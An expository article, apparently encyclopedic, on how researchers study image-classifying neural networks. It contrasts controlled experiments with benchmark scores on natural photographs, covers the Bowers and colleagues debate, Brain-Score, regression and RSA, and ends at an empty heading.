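# Controlled experiments and observational analysis in the study of vision networks trained on natural images

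## Vision networks, natural images and two ways of studying them

A vision network is an artificial neural network that computes something from an image, most often the category of the object shown. Such networks became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one named AlexNet won an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million of these photographs and then sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong only if the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the year before. Later networks brought the rate below 1%.

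A network learns the rules for telling a beagle from a teapot through training, rather than getting them from a programmer. The rules are stored as settings of millions of numbers, and reading the numbers does not reveal them. Researchers therefore study a trained network somewhat as biologists study an animal, and they disagree about method. One approach is to observe the network at work on ordinary photographs. The other is to change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Much of the disagreement is about whether a network that predicts human brain activity and behaviour well is for that reason a good model of human vision.

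### From pixels to activations

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network consists of units arranged in layers. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. Without the non-linear step, each output of a stack of layers would be a weighted sum of the pixel values. A layer's activations together form its representation of the image. In a network built for classification, the last layer holds one score per category, and the network assigns the image to the category with the highest score.

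Convolutional networks such as AlexNet restrict the input each unit receives. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives an example with an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high. A filter of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. The filter fits into 28 positions along each side, so it produces a map of 28 × 28 activations. Six filters produce six maps, and the next layer's filters slide over all six at once. Because every position in a map shares the same weights, a pattern produces the same activation wherever it appears in the image.

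A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With filters K pixels wide, the field after L layers is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels across, which in the example gives five pixels after one layer and nine after two. Because the field grows slowly, most convolutional networks also shrink their maps along the way, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, a step called pooling. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a particular angle or to pairs of opposed colours, and deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) calls locality.

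Vision transformers drop most of that assumption. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the network adds a second list that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra list at the front, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The network then applies a series of layers that alternate two operations. In self-attention, it computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others, and adds to the patch a mixture of their information in those proportions. A small conventional network then processes each patch separately. After the final layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

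A transformer can combine opposite corners of a picture in its first layer, but it has to learn from scratch which patches lie next to each other, which takes a lot of data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat them. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the lowest layers mix short-range and long-range attention, but did not learn the short-range kind when trained on ImageNet alone. A finding about one architecture or amount of data may therefore not hold for another. Many of the best-known experiments on vision networks used convolutional networks, but transformers have dominated the field since about 2021.

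### Labels, captions or neither

Training starts with random weights. For each batch of images, a loss function measures how bad the network's output is as a single number, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The main training methods use different loss functions.

In the oldest training method, people label each photograph with a category, and the loss is high when the network gives that category a low score. ImageNet, a dataset of labeled photographs, has a version with 1,000 categories and a larger one with about 21,000 categories and 14 million images.

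A second method trains on photographs and their accompanying text. Most of this work follows CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In CLIP, an image network and a text network each produce a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar for an image and its own caption and less similar for mismatched pairs. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its list with those for the names of the candidate categories. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes this contrastive training as the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual representations, and *Clipstral* (2026) extends the two-network scheme to video.

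The third method, self-supervised learning, needs neither labels nor captions. DINOv3, a network from Meta, learns to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph and to predict the representations of hidden patches. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used an automatic procedure to select 1.689 billion that covered the range of subjects more evenly. They then added existing collections, including ImageNet.

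These losses do not refer to shape or to the boundaries of objects. Training leads the network to use whatever properties of the photographs lower the loss.

### Why properties of photographs go together

In natural images, meaning photographs of ordinary scenes and objects, many properties occur together. A lemon is oval, yellow and dimpled. Faces share a shape, but they also tend to share colour and texture. Objects also tend to appear in particular surroundings because of how animals live and how people use things. Cows, for example, stand on grass because they eat it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP answers "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks even when the labelled object is something else, probably because tracks and trains appear together so often in its training images. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision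 Transformers* (2025), some ImageNet photographs contain a person next to the labelled object, and networks then tend to rely on the person.

An object's surroundings carry considerable information about its category. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with plausible background. Six networks still identified the missing object's category in 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds instead reduced accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. The networks got most of their information from the object and some from its surroundings.

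A confound is a second property that varies together with the one a researcher cares about, so that either could explain the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

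In a toy example from the same article, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on every such picture, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule the network uses. But the network's accuracy dropped to chance on pictures with the objects in new places, so it had learned to go by location.

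### Observational analysis and controlled experiments

Observational analysis means studying a trained network's responses to images that nobody altered to test a hypothesis. A researcher might collect the photographs that most strongly activate a unit and describe what they share, or measure how well the network's activations predict recordings from a monkey's brain. A controlled experiment changes one chosen factor, holds the others as constant as possible and measures the effect. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinction in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, between controlled experiments and what they call "prediction-based" ones. In a later reply to critics, Bowers et al. call the brain and behaviour benchmarks "observational". Whether a result is experimental or observational depends on what the researcher compares. If a set of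 pictures deliberately varies the size and position of objects, but the researcher averages over all sizes and positions to get one score, the result is observational.

An experimenter can change the images shown to a network, the inside of the trained network, or the training. Bowers and colleagues give the example of showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings to find out how much recognition depends on shape and how much on colour and texture. Inside a trained network, researchers silence a unit (ablation) or overwrite its activation with the value it had for a different picture, and see whether the network's answer changes. To study training, they train two networks that differ in only one respect, such as the pictures they learn from.

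Holding everything else constant is difficult. Bersch and colleagues note that pasting an object into a new scene can itself lower accuracy, through changes of scale or leftover traces of the cut, so a fair comparison compares pasted pictures with other pasted pictures. Training comparisons have a similar weakness. Siméoni and colleagues used the same recipe to train networks on the raw Instagram pool and on their selected images, and accuracy in recognising plant and animal species rose from 70.1% to 87.0%. The selection evidently helped, but the two collections differ in many ways, and the comparison does not show which differences mattered.

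### Understandable and human-like

People often conflate two claims about vision networks. The first is that a network contains mechanisms people can understand. The second is that the network's mechanisms or representations resemble those of human vision. A mechanism here is the set of parts and operations that turn an image into a particular output. Some researchers look for mechanisms in circuits, which are small groups of connected units that carry out one computation.

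The first claim is true of the star-and-moon network, because its rule can be stated in one sentence, "top right or bottom left means star". The second claim is false of it, because people classify the same pictures by shape.

Conversely, a model could resemble human vision as closely as possible without revealing how it works. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) describes a replica model, a computer copy of the human brain that captures everything down to single nerve impulses. Whether anyone could build one is an open question. Having one would not tell researchers how it recognises a cow. To find out, they would have to experiment on the copy, for example by knocking out its dopamine system, as they now experiment on animals. Wichmann and Geirhos raise a more realistic version of this concern, that object recognition may be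 so complex that no simple model predicts it well. In that case, the networks closest to human behaviour could also be among the hardest to understand.

The first claim can be worth pursuing on its own. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest treating networks as a separate visual species, whose differences from people are informative in themselves. They also point out a difficulty for the second claim: vision scientists often cannot say which features of human vision a model should reproduce. For instance, it is unclear whether a good model should be susceptible to visual illusions.

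### Four purposes of an experiment

A researcher's purpose determines whether they need an experiment, and which one. Suppose someone finds a unit whose strongest activations all come from photographs of cows in pastures.

Observation alone is enough to find a hypothesis. The photographs suggest that the unit responds to cows, to grass, or perhaps to brown shapes on green. Studying networks can even lead to hypotheses about brains. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a network analysis which proposed that some puzzling motion-sensitive neurons in macaques help decide whether the animal's own movement and the movement of the scene have a common source. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats such analyses as a first step, to be followed by an experiment that tests what they suggested. The best experiment is usually possible in an artificial network, though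 it is often impossible in a living brain.

To show that the network uses some piece of information, researchers have to intervene. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is present in a representation from information that affects the network's later computation. A researcher may be able to tell from a layer whether a picture contains grass even if the grass doesn't affect the answer. Replacing the grass with sand while leaving the cow unchanged shows whether the answer depends on the grass, and silencing the unit shows whether it depends on that unit. Even a clear effect doesn't establish exactly what the unit does, and a weak effect can be misleading because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

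To show that the network works as people do, researchers have to show people the same altered pictures and compare more than the direction of the effect. Geirhos and colleagues note that context also influences human vision, since people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but that missing context harms people's answers much less than a network's. Saying only that both use the background would be true but would hide this difference. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world outside it, and that testing the hypothesis requires independent evidence.

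Explaining why training produced a mechanism is a separate task, because studying one finished network cannot show what different training would have produced. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, one can train the same design on pictures in which cows stand equally often on grass, sand and tarmac, and see whether the reliance disappears. Repeating each training run from several random starting points helps, because two networks can differ by chance. The network's design may also be part of the explanation. The star-and-moon network, which took the location shortcut, connected every unit to the whole image. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking that shortcut.

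## The arguments for controlled experiments and for natural images

In 2023, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with commentaries by other researchers and a response to them. The article disputes the claim, which had become common among people who study vision networks, that these networks are the best existing models of how humans recognise objects. The claim rests on evidence that networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model and best predict which mistakes people make and how brains respond to images. Bowers and colleagues doubt some of these results, but their main objection is that a network could achieve all of them while working quite differently from human vision.

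### Two clocks and a thousand photographs

They borrow an example from Guest and Martin. A digital clock predicts the reading of a mechanical clock perfectly, although one runs on a chip and the other on springs and gears. Someone who had only the readings could compare them for years without discovering this difference. An intervention such as removing the battery would reveal it, because only the digital clock would stop.

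Bowers and colleagues argue that a network that performs like people may not process images like people, because networks often reach the right answer in ways that people never do. Malhotra and colleagues added a pixel, or a small cloud of pixels, to photographs in a way that depended on the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixels rather than the objects, even when a single pixel was almost invisible to people. In simulations, the same group found that such networks can still score well in comparisons with monkey brains.

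Suppose a test consists of 1,000 photographs of animals, and the correct label always matches the animal's shape. The texture matches the same animal in 980 of them and a different animal in the other 20, as when a hairless cat has skin like an elephant's. A model that uses only shape gets all 1,000 right, while a model that uses only texture gets 980 right, or 98%. If people go by shape, the texture model also agrees with them 98% of the time, so comparing the models with human answers instead of labels gives the same scores.

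A researcher cannot infer the cause of the gap of two percentage points from the scores alone, because a shape model that misjudged one outline in fifty would also score 98%. A smaller test might not show a gap at all. If a researcher draws 50 of the 1,000 photographs at random, there is a little over a one in three chance that the sample contains none of the 20 exceptions, and both models then score 100%.

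A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The shape model labels this image "cat" and the texture model labels it "elephant". They differ in this way on every cue-conflict image, so on 100 of them the shape model gives 100 shape labels and the texture model gives none.

The photographs are still useful because, unlike the cue-conflict images, they show whether a model can recognise animals in ordinary scenes and how often the difference between the models would matter there, which is in 20 cases out of 1,000. Cue-conflict images also leave open how a network treats an ordinary photograph, since it could weigh shape and texture differently when the two agree. A researcher who scored the 20 exceptions separately would find 20 correct answers from one model and none from the other, but the reason would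 be uncertain because nobody chose these photographs to be normal in other respects. If most of them were also dark, a model that failed on them might be failing because of the light.

### Guidance for theory, and the models left out

Bowers and colleagues argue that scores are of little use to theorists even when the similarity behind them is real. Researchers treat how well people predict one another's responses as the best score a model could get, and call it the noise ceiling. A network usually predicts human responses less well than this, but the size of the gap does not show whether researchers should train on more lifelike photographs, add connections from later layers back to earlier ones, or do something else. Comparing networks with different scores rarely helps, since the networks tend to differ in design, learning rule and loss function at once. But a network that answers by texture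 in a cue-conflict experiment has a specific fault, and researchers can look for changes to its training or design that would make it use shape.

Scoring models on photographs also limits which theories can be compared. A benchmark such as Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, can include only image-computable models. These are models specified fully enough to produce a prediction for any image. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by its simple parts and how they fit together. Hummel and Biederman later built the theory into JIM, a small neural network that recognises simple line drawings. JIM cannot process photographs, so it has no meaningful Brain-Score. Yet it reproduces findings about human vision that most networks trained on photographs do not, such as people's sensitivity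 to how an object's parts are arranged. Bowers and colleagues add that psychologists in the 1980s judged even the simple neural networks of the time by whether they could account for a wide range of experiments.

The clock argument is logical and applies to any score that measures only agreement, however large the dataset. The complaint about guidance applies mainly to a single averaged score, because a benchmark could instead report how a network responds to each change in the images. Whether excluding JIM is a mistake depends on what a model of vision is for, and this became one of the main points of dispute in the commentaries.

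### Severe tests

Bowers and colleagues take their standard of good evidence from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably fail it if false, and only if false. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) gives a minimum version of this requirement, which is that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

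Testing a model on the thousand photographs does not meet this requirement. Suppose researchers accept the claim that a model classifies images by shape if it gets at least 95% of the photographs right. The texture model passes with 98%, although the claim is false for it. Suppose they instead require at least 95 shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The texture model gives none, and a model that picked one of the two cues at random each time would have practically no chance of passing. But this test is severe only for the choice between shape and texture. A model that recognised cats by the outline of an ear might pass it without combining the parts of a shape as people do.

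Mayo describes such an experiment. People and networks learned to sort objects from labelled examples, without being told that the category depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. Both did well on new objects that kept the arrangement. When the experimenters swapped the positions of the same parts, people changed their answers but the networks did not, so the networks had learned the parts but not their arrangement. The earlier agreement could not have revealed this, because the parts and their arrangement had always appeared together. Mayo suggests calling such results "falsifying" instead of "negative", which usually describes studies that failed to find an effect. She also doubts that adjusting a network until its answers match people's would restore support for the claim that both track the same thing.

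According to Bowers and colleagues, severe tests are rare partly because reviewers and editors prefer studies that report similarities or offer a "solution" to a difference. Bowers gives a recent example in a comment under Mayo's post. Centaur, a model built to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, did better than specialised cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, each time on withheld data from the same experiment. When Bowers and others changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven, and it could produce a correct response with a reaction time of one millisecond. *Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to print the critique. By Bowers's account, the editor wrote that Centaur's creators did not present it as a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations.

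The digit results are evidence against any claim that Centaur remembers as people do, but it may well still be useful for forecasting the results of ordinary experiments. The evidence that journals are biased comes mostly from authors whose work they rejected. Bowers himself mentions one sign of change, a Brain-Score competition that invited researchers to build tests that make models fail.

### The replies

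In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues concede that psychologists have documented features of human vision that networks should explain and do not. But they call the choice between benchmarks and experiments a false dichotomy, since both compare a model's predictions with data. An experiment can settle a narrow question, but the experimenter's theory determines which question that is, and the answer may miss what makes vision difficult under realistic conditions. With a large set of natural images, researchers can compare many models on a broad range of data, but the result may be inconclusive. Golan and colleagues want models that can account for both kinds of data and for everything in between.

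Golan and colleagues also argue that no experiment could refute neural networks in general, because networks of one kind or another can implement almost any computation. Each individual network, with its particular design and training, is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. On this view, a long list of failures is to be expected in a healthy field. After researchers discovered that networks rely on texture, for example, others developed training methods that made them rely more on larger structures in the image. Golan and colleagues cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that every theory faces contrary evidence from the start and that scientists should therefore compare theories with one another.

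They also argue that image-computable models are easier to test severely than verbal theories are. Such a model makes a prediction for every possible image. Researchers can search for the image on which two models' predictions differ most, or for one that a model predicts will excite a neuron more strongly than any photograph does, and then test those predictions. A verbal theory about the parts of objects often makes no definite prediction for a given photograph, so the photograph cannot count as evidence against it.

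In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), who include creators of Brain-Score, argue that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering a better one. They also argue that psychology's habit of building a separate model for each phenomenon will never produce a general account of vision. Experimenters make a hypothesis testable by using only special images, such as simple shapes or illusory contours, which cover almost none of the images a person could see. In 1973, the cognitive scientist Allen Newell similarly warned psychologists that they could not win a game of twenty questions against nature.

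DiCarlo and colleagues maintain that any experiment can become a benchmark, and they had begun to convert the ones that Bowers and colleagues cite. One was a study by Baker and Elder of whether recognition depends on how the parts of a shape are arranged. Some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two other cited papers tested networks but not people, so they could not show that networks differ from people. Three more reported human data, such as reaction times, that most networks have no standard way to predict. DiCarlo and colleagues regard this as a gap that future models should fill.

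Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) take a position between the two camps in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (a DNN is a deep neural network). They agree that some researchers have made exaggerated claims, and that networks differ from people even in recognising ordinary objects. But they argue that any such difference describes networks only at one point in time. Networks used to cope badly with distorted images and rely on texture, but some now match or outperform people on many distortions, and some rely on shape about as much as people do. The three researchers also find it unsurprising that a network trained to name objects in still photographs fails at other visual tasks, just as nobody expects a model of motion perception to predict illusions of brightness. For many of these tasks, no traditional image-computable model succeeds either. Wichmann and colleagues want models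 that both predict and explain data from experiments and from observation.

### The response

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, deny that they want psychologists to abandon neural networks. Their first recommendation is to keep working with networks that recognise photographs, and to change the networks' design and training until they reproduce the experimental findings. They accept that experiments and benchmarks both test predictions, but they care about whether a study can explain why a prediction succeeded, because researchers could have a network that predicted brain activity perfectly and still not know how it did so.

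They reject the idea of a range of methods between observation and experiment, because a study either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or does not. Images can be more or less natural, but researchers can run controlled experiments with any of them. They also point out that Golan and colleagues' examples of progress began with experiments. Researchers discovered the reliance on texture by making images that do not occur in nature, and they discovered adversarial images, in which tiny changes make a network give a wrong answer, in the same way.

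On image-computability, they hold that the ability to recognise photographs is welcome but should not be required of a model. The theory of evolution explains a great deal without making precise predictions, and a theory of vision could be valuable in the same way. They welcome the addition of experiments to Brain-Score, provided that the benchmark measures how well a network reproduces the effect of each manipulation instead of averaging over the conditions. They are also building their own collection of experiments, a toolbox named MindSet. They note that Baker and Elder reported a large difference between people and all four networks tested, including a vision transformer.

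Even an intervention can leave a confound in place, as one exchange in the debate shows. Two other commentators, Love and Mok, cited an experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced the activations in one layer of a network with brain recordings for the same picture, after converting the recordings into the network's format. The network still recognised objects more often than expected by chance. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. More importantly, shape and texture go together in photographs, so the conversion could have turned signals about shape in the brain into signals about texture in the network. The experiment showed that brain signals can drive the network's answers to some extent, but not that the two systems represent the same thing.

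None of the three commentaries by Golan, DiCarlo and Wichmann and their colleagues refutes the argument about the clocks. Golan and colleagues come close to granting it when they write that natural images risk inconclusive results. Even the progress that Wichmann and colleagues report, such as the greater use of shape, was found using deliberately altered images. The commentaries are more persuasive on image-computability. JIM makes no predictions about photographs, so photographs cannot prove it wrong, yet most of what people recognise looks more like a photograph than like a line drawing. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand one feature of vision, but JIM leaves out most of what a model of everyday object recognition needs to explain.

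### Gratings or photographs

Vision scientists had a similar argument about living neurons before deep networks became common. The traditional way to study a neuron in an animal's visual system is to show the animal simple artificial patterns, such as gratings of parallel stripes, and vary one property at a time. In *A natural approach to studying vision* (2005), Felsen and Dan questioned whether this was enough to understand how the visual system works in real life, and argued that experimenters also needed natural stimuli. In *How close are we to understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field listed simplified stimuli among several biases that had made V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, look better understood than it was. They estimated that scientists could account for no more than about a fifth of what V1 does.

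Rust and Movshon replied in the same year with *In praise of artifice*. They agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but objected to using such scenes as the main tool for finding the theory. They argued, as quoted by Bowers and colleagues, that the statistics of natural images are "complex and poorly understood", and that a researcher who does not know what an image contains can hardly use it for a well-controlled experiment. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a forest, the cause could be an edge, the contrast, the spacing of the trunks or a combination of these. They recommended building models with artificial patterns and then testing them on natural images, so the two sides disagreed mainly about when to use natural images.

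Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) showed in *Why is real-world visual object recognition hard?* what can go wrong when a model is tested on uncontrolled photographs. They built a deliberately simple model based on what scientists knew about V1, with filters for edges of various sizes and angles followed by a standard classifier. It did better than the leading systems of the time on Caltech-101, a popular collection of photographs in about a hundred categories, even though it had no special mechanism for recognising an object that moves, turns or changes size and should therefore have performed poorly.

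The experimenters then made a test that looked much easier. It had only two categories, cars and planes, but they varied the position, size and viewpoint of the objects. As the variation increased, the simple model's accuracy fell towards chance. The photographs had contained many categories but too little of the variation that makes recognition hard, partly because photographers tend to centre their subjects and show them from familiar angles. Real photographs can therefore be a poor sample of what vision has to deal with in the real world. People who build benchmarks can share these doubts about uncontrolled photographs. DiCarlo, for example, later helped create Brain-Score.

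Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) found a related problem in *In praise of artifice reloaded*. They fitted a standard model of early vision to people's ratings of distorted photographs. The model predicted the ratings well but got a basic effect wrong, namely how much harder a pattern becomes to see when another pattern overlaps it. The ratings had not been enough to determine the model, and large collections of photographs probably contain too few cases in which this effect stands out. The researchers used a few well-chosen artificial patterns to find and correct the fault, and used the photographs to check that the corrected model still predicted the ratings well.

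### Simple tasks can hide mechanisms too

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that simple experiments can also mislead researchers. They imagine doctors who study the heart only in people lying at rest. The measurements would be clean and repeatable, but the doctors would learn little about how the heart adapts to running or fear, which is much of what it evolved to do.

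In human vision, for example, brain recordings show an early response about 100 milliseconds after a person's eyes come to rest on a new spot. Most of the evidence came from people who kept their eyes still while experimenters showed them pictures. When Amme and colleagues let people look around freely, the timing of the response followed the start of the eye movement, not its end. The simplified procedure had removed distractions but had also changed the response.

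Several mechanisms can also solve a simple task equally well. Carvalho and Lampinen cite experiments by Collins on how people learn by trial and error which response goes with which object. With two or three objects, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm behaves much like a combination of short-term memory and simple association. The two explanations predict different behavior only when people have to learn about more objects than short-term memory can hold. When the task varies too little, both explanations fit equally well, as they do when shape and texture are regularly paired in the thousand photographs.

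Some solutions to simple tasks would also fail on larger ones. In a maze with about 13 locations, planning each route from scratch takes so little work that it looks the same as recalling a route prepared in advance. In a large environment, planning this way would be slow, but people often decide quickly. The same problem arises with models of vision. A program that compares two outlines point by point can judge whether simple shapes are the same, but it would help little with two photographs of one chair taken from different sides.

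In his blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen describes a version of this trap as "setting your own homework". A researcher who believes that the mind works by logic designs a logic puzzle and then shows that a logic program solves it. The researcher learns little from this about how people recognise which problems need logic, or whether they use it at all. Lampinen admits that he has designed tests alongside the algorithms he expected to pass them. Carvalho and Lampinen suggest that researchers who suspect a weakness in existing models should publish the test before they start work on a new model, which should also have to pass the older tests.

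### Combining naturalness with control

Carvalho and Lampinen propose starting from a wide range of natural material and changing the property of interest, even in ways that never occur in nature. They do not propose a return to uncontrolled photographs. They note that natural features are confounded, and that natural data often contain few of the difficult cases that would expose a fault, so an average score hides it. One of their main examples is cue-conflict images, which take shapes and textures from real objects and change only the usual pairing between them.

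The variety of natural images helps researchers estimate average effects. If a researcher replaces the grass with sand in one photograph of a cow, the result may depend on that cow and that field. Making the same replacement in 500 photographs, with different animals, distances and lighting, gives an estimate of the average effect of grass, because factors that vary at random across the photographs tend to cancel out. This partly answers the objection by Rust and Movshon, since an experimenter no longer has to understand everything in a photograph to change one thing in it. But the experimenter still has to know what else the manipulation changed, because averaging does not remove side effects that occur in every altered photograph, such as the traces of cutting and pasting that Bersch and colleagues warn about.

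Bowers disagreed with part of this in the comments under Lampinen's post, arguing that people in experiments have already had a lifetime of rich visual experience. An artificial image therefore tests a system shaped by natural experience, and a network that responds to it differently from people has found a different solution. This reply separates training on simple stimuli from testing with them, which the word "toy" can conflate. Much of Lampinen's evidence concerns systems that *learn* in simple settings. In one of his examples, an agent that learned to follow instructions by acting in a simulated three-dimensional world could follow new combinations of words perfectly, while a model that learned from still images of that world did much worse. This is a good reason not to train a vision model on simple shapes alone, but a weaker reason not to test a network with them after it has learned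 from millions of photographs.

Lampinen answered that he valued simple experiments and had never argued for relying on correlations. He worried that a model can account for a set of narrow experiments and still solve the problem differently from people. He also asked why critics who know what networks lack do not add it to a network while preserving its other abilities. Bowers replied that showing how a model fails is useful whether or not anyone can fix it.

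They also disagreed about whether particular experiments were severe enough tests. Lampinen pointed to a study that combined natural material with a controlled comparison. Researchers used a language model to find sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and the predictions came true. Bowers accepted that this was an experiment but did not regard it as a severe test, because the sentences that excited the brain were more complex, and many theories, or a person with no theory, would have predicted that complex sentences would do so.

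Their other example concerns the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory. Researchers had long disagreed about whether people also need it to pick the odd one out from a set of pictures. Some found that patients with damage there did worse on "complex" pictures, while others found no such effect. Bonnen and colleagues ran the original pictures from these studies through vision networks. Carvalho and Lampinen report that people needed the lobe only when the network's representations were not enough to identify the odd one out. The earlier results conflicted because researchers had judged complexity differently from one study to the next. A model restricted to line drawings could not have sorted the pictures in this way.

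Bowers did not accept the conclusion because it assumes that the network can stand in for the human visual cortex, which is the point in dispute. Even if the network only measures how hard the pictures are, the sorting of the old experiments could still be right. But the claim about what the visual cortex can do without help from the medial temporal lobe depends on the network being a valid stand-in. A stricter test would use two sets of new photographs of objects. In the first, the network would find the odd one out easily, while the older definitions of complexity would predict that patients fail. In the second, the predictions would be reversed.

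## Scoring networks by how well they predict brains and behaviour

The main evidence that a network can stand in for part of the visual cortex comes from scores of how closely its responses match those of people or monkeys shown the same pictures. Most of the brain recordings come from the ventral stream, the series of areas that primates use to recognise objects. It begins in V1 and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which handles the most complex visual features. Researchers compare networks with these recordings using linear regression or representational similarity analysis (RSA), and with people's answers using a measure called error consistency.

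### Predicting neurons by regression

Brain-Score uses regression for its brain recordings. Suppose an electrode in a monkey's IT picks up a strong response to some photographs and a weak one to others. A researcher takes the activations of one network layer for the same photographs and looks for a weighted sum of them that reproduces the responses:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each a is the activation of one unit, each w is a weight chosen for this electrode, and b is a constant. A layer can have hundreds of thousands of units, far more than there are photographs, so some set of weights would fit the recordings by chance. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights (ridge regression) and measure the fit only on photographs they didn't use to choose the weights.

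*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the procedure for V4 and IT. The data are neural responses to 2,560 images, recorded by 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. The researchers fit the regression on 90% of the images, use it to predict the responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

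Researchers then divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, which is below 1 because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same picture. If the correlation is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8, the network's score is 0.5.

A high score means a weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts how the neurons respond to new pictures of the same kind. The layer must contain the information needed for this prediction, but the network does not have to use that information to name the object, and the information may be much less prominent in the layer than in the brain.

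The score also depends on how many recordings the researcher has. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) fitted regressions with increasing numbers of recorded responses while leaving the networks unchanged. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of responses doubled. For four of their datasets, the fitted curves lead to a perfect score, though only when extrapolated far beyond the data. A modest score may therefore reflect a shortage of recordings as well as a fault in the network.

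### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain region without fitting weights. The researcher takes two images and correlates the network's activations for one with its activations for the other. One minus this correlation is the pair's dissimilarity, which is 0 if the activations are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. Repeating this for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n images gives a list of dissimilarities. The researcher makes the same list for the brain region, and the rank correlation between the two lists is the network's score. The score is high if the pairs fall in a similar order for both, for example with a cow and a horse among the most similar pairs and a cow and a teapot among the least similar.

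RSA does not require matching individual units to individual neurons, so it can compare systems as different as a network, a brain scan and a set of human similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses it for this reason. However, RSA does not preserve which properties made two images similar. It can show that a network and a brain both represent cows and horses as similar, but not whether either does so because of the animals' shape, their colour or the fields behind them.

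### Comparing mistakes

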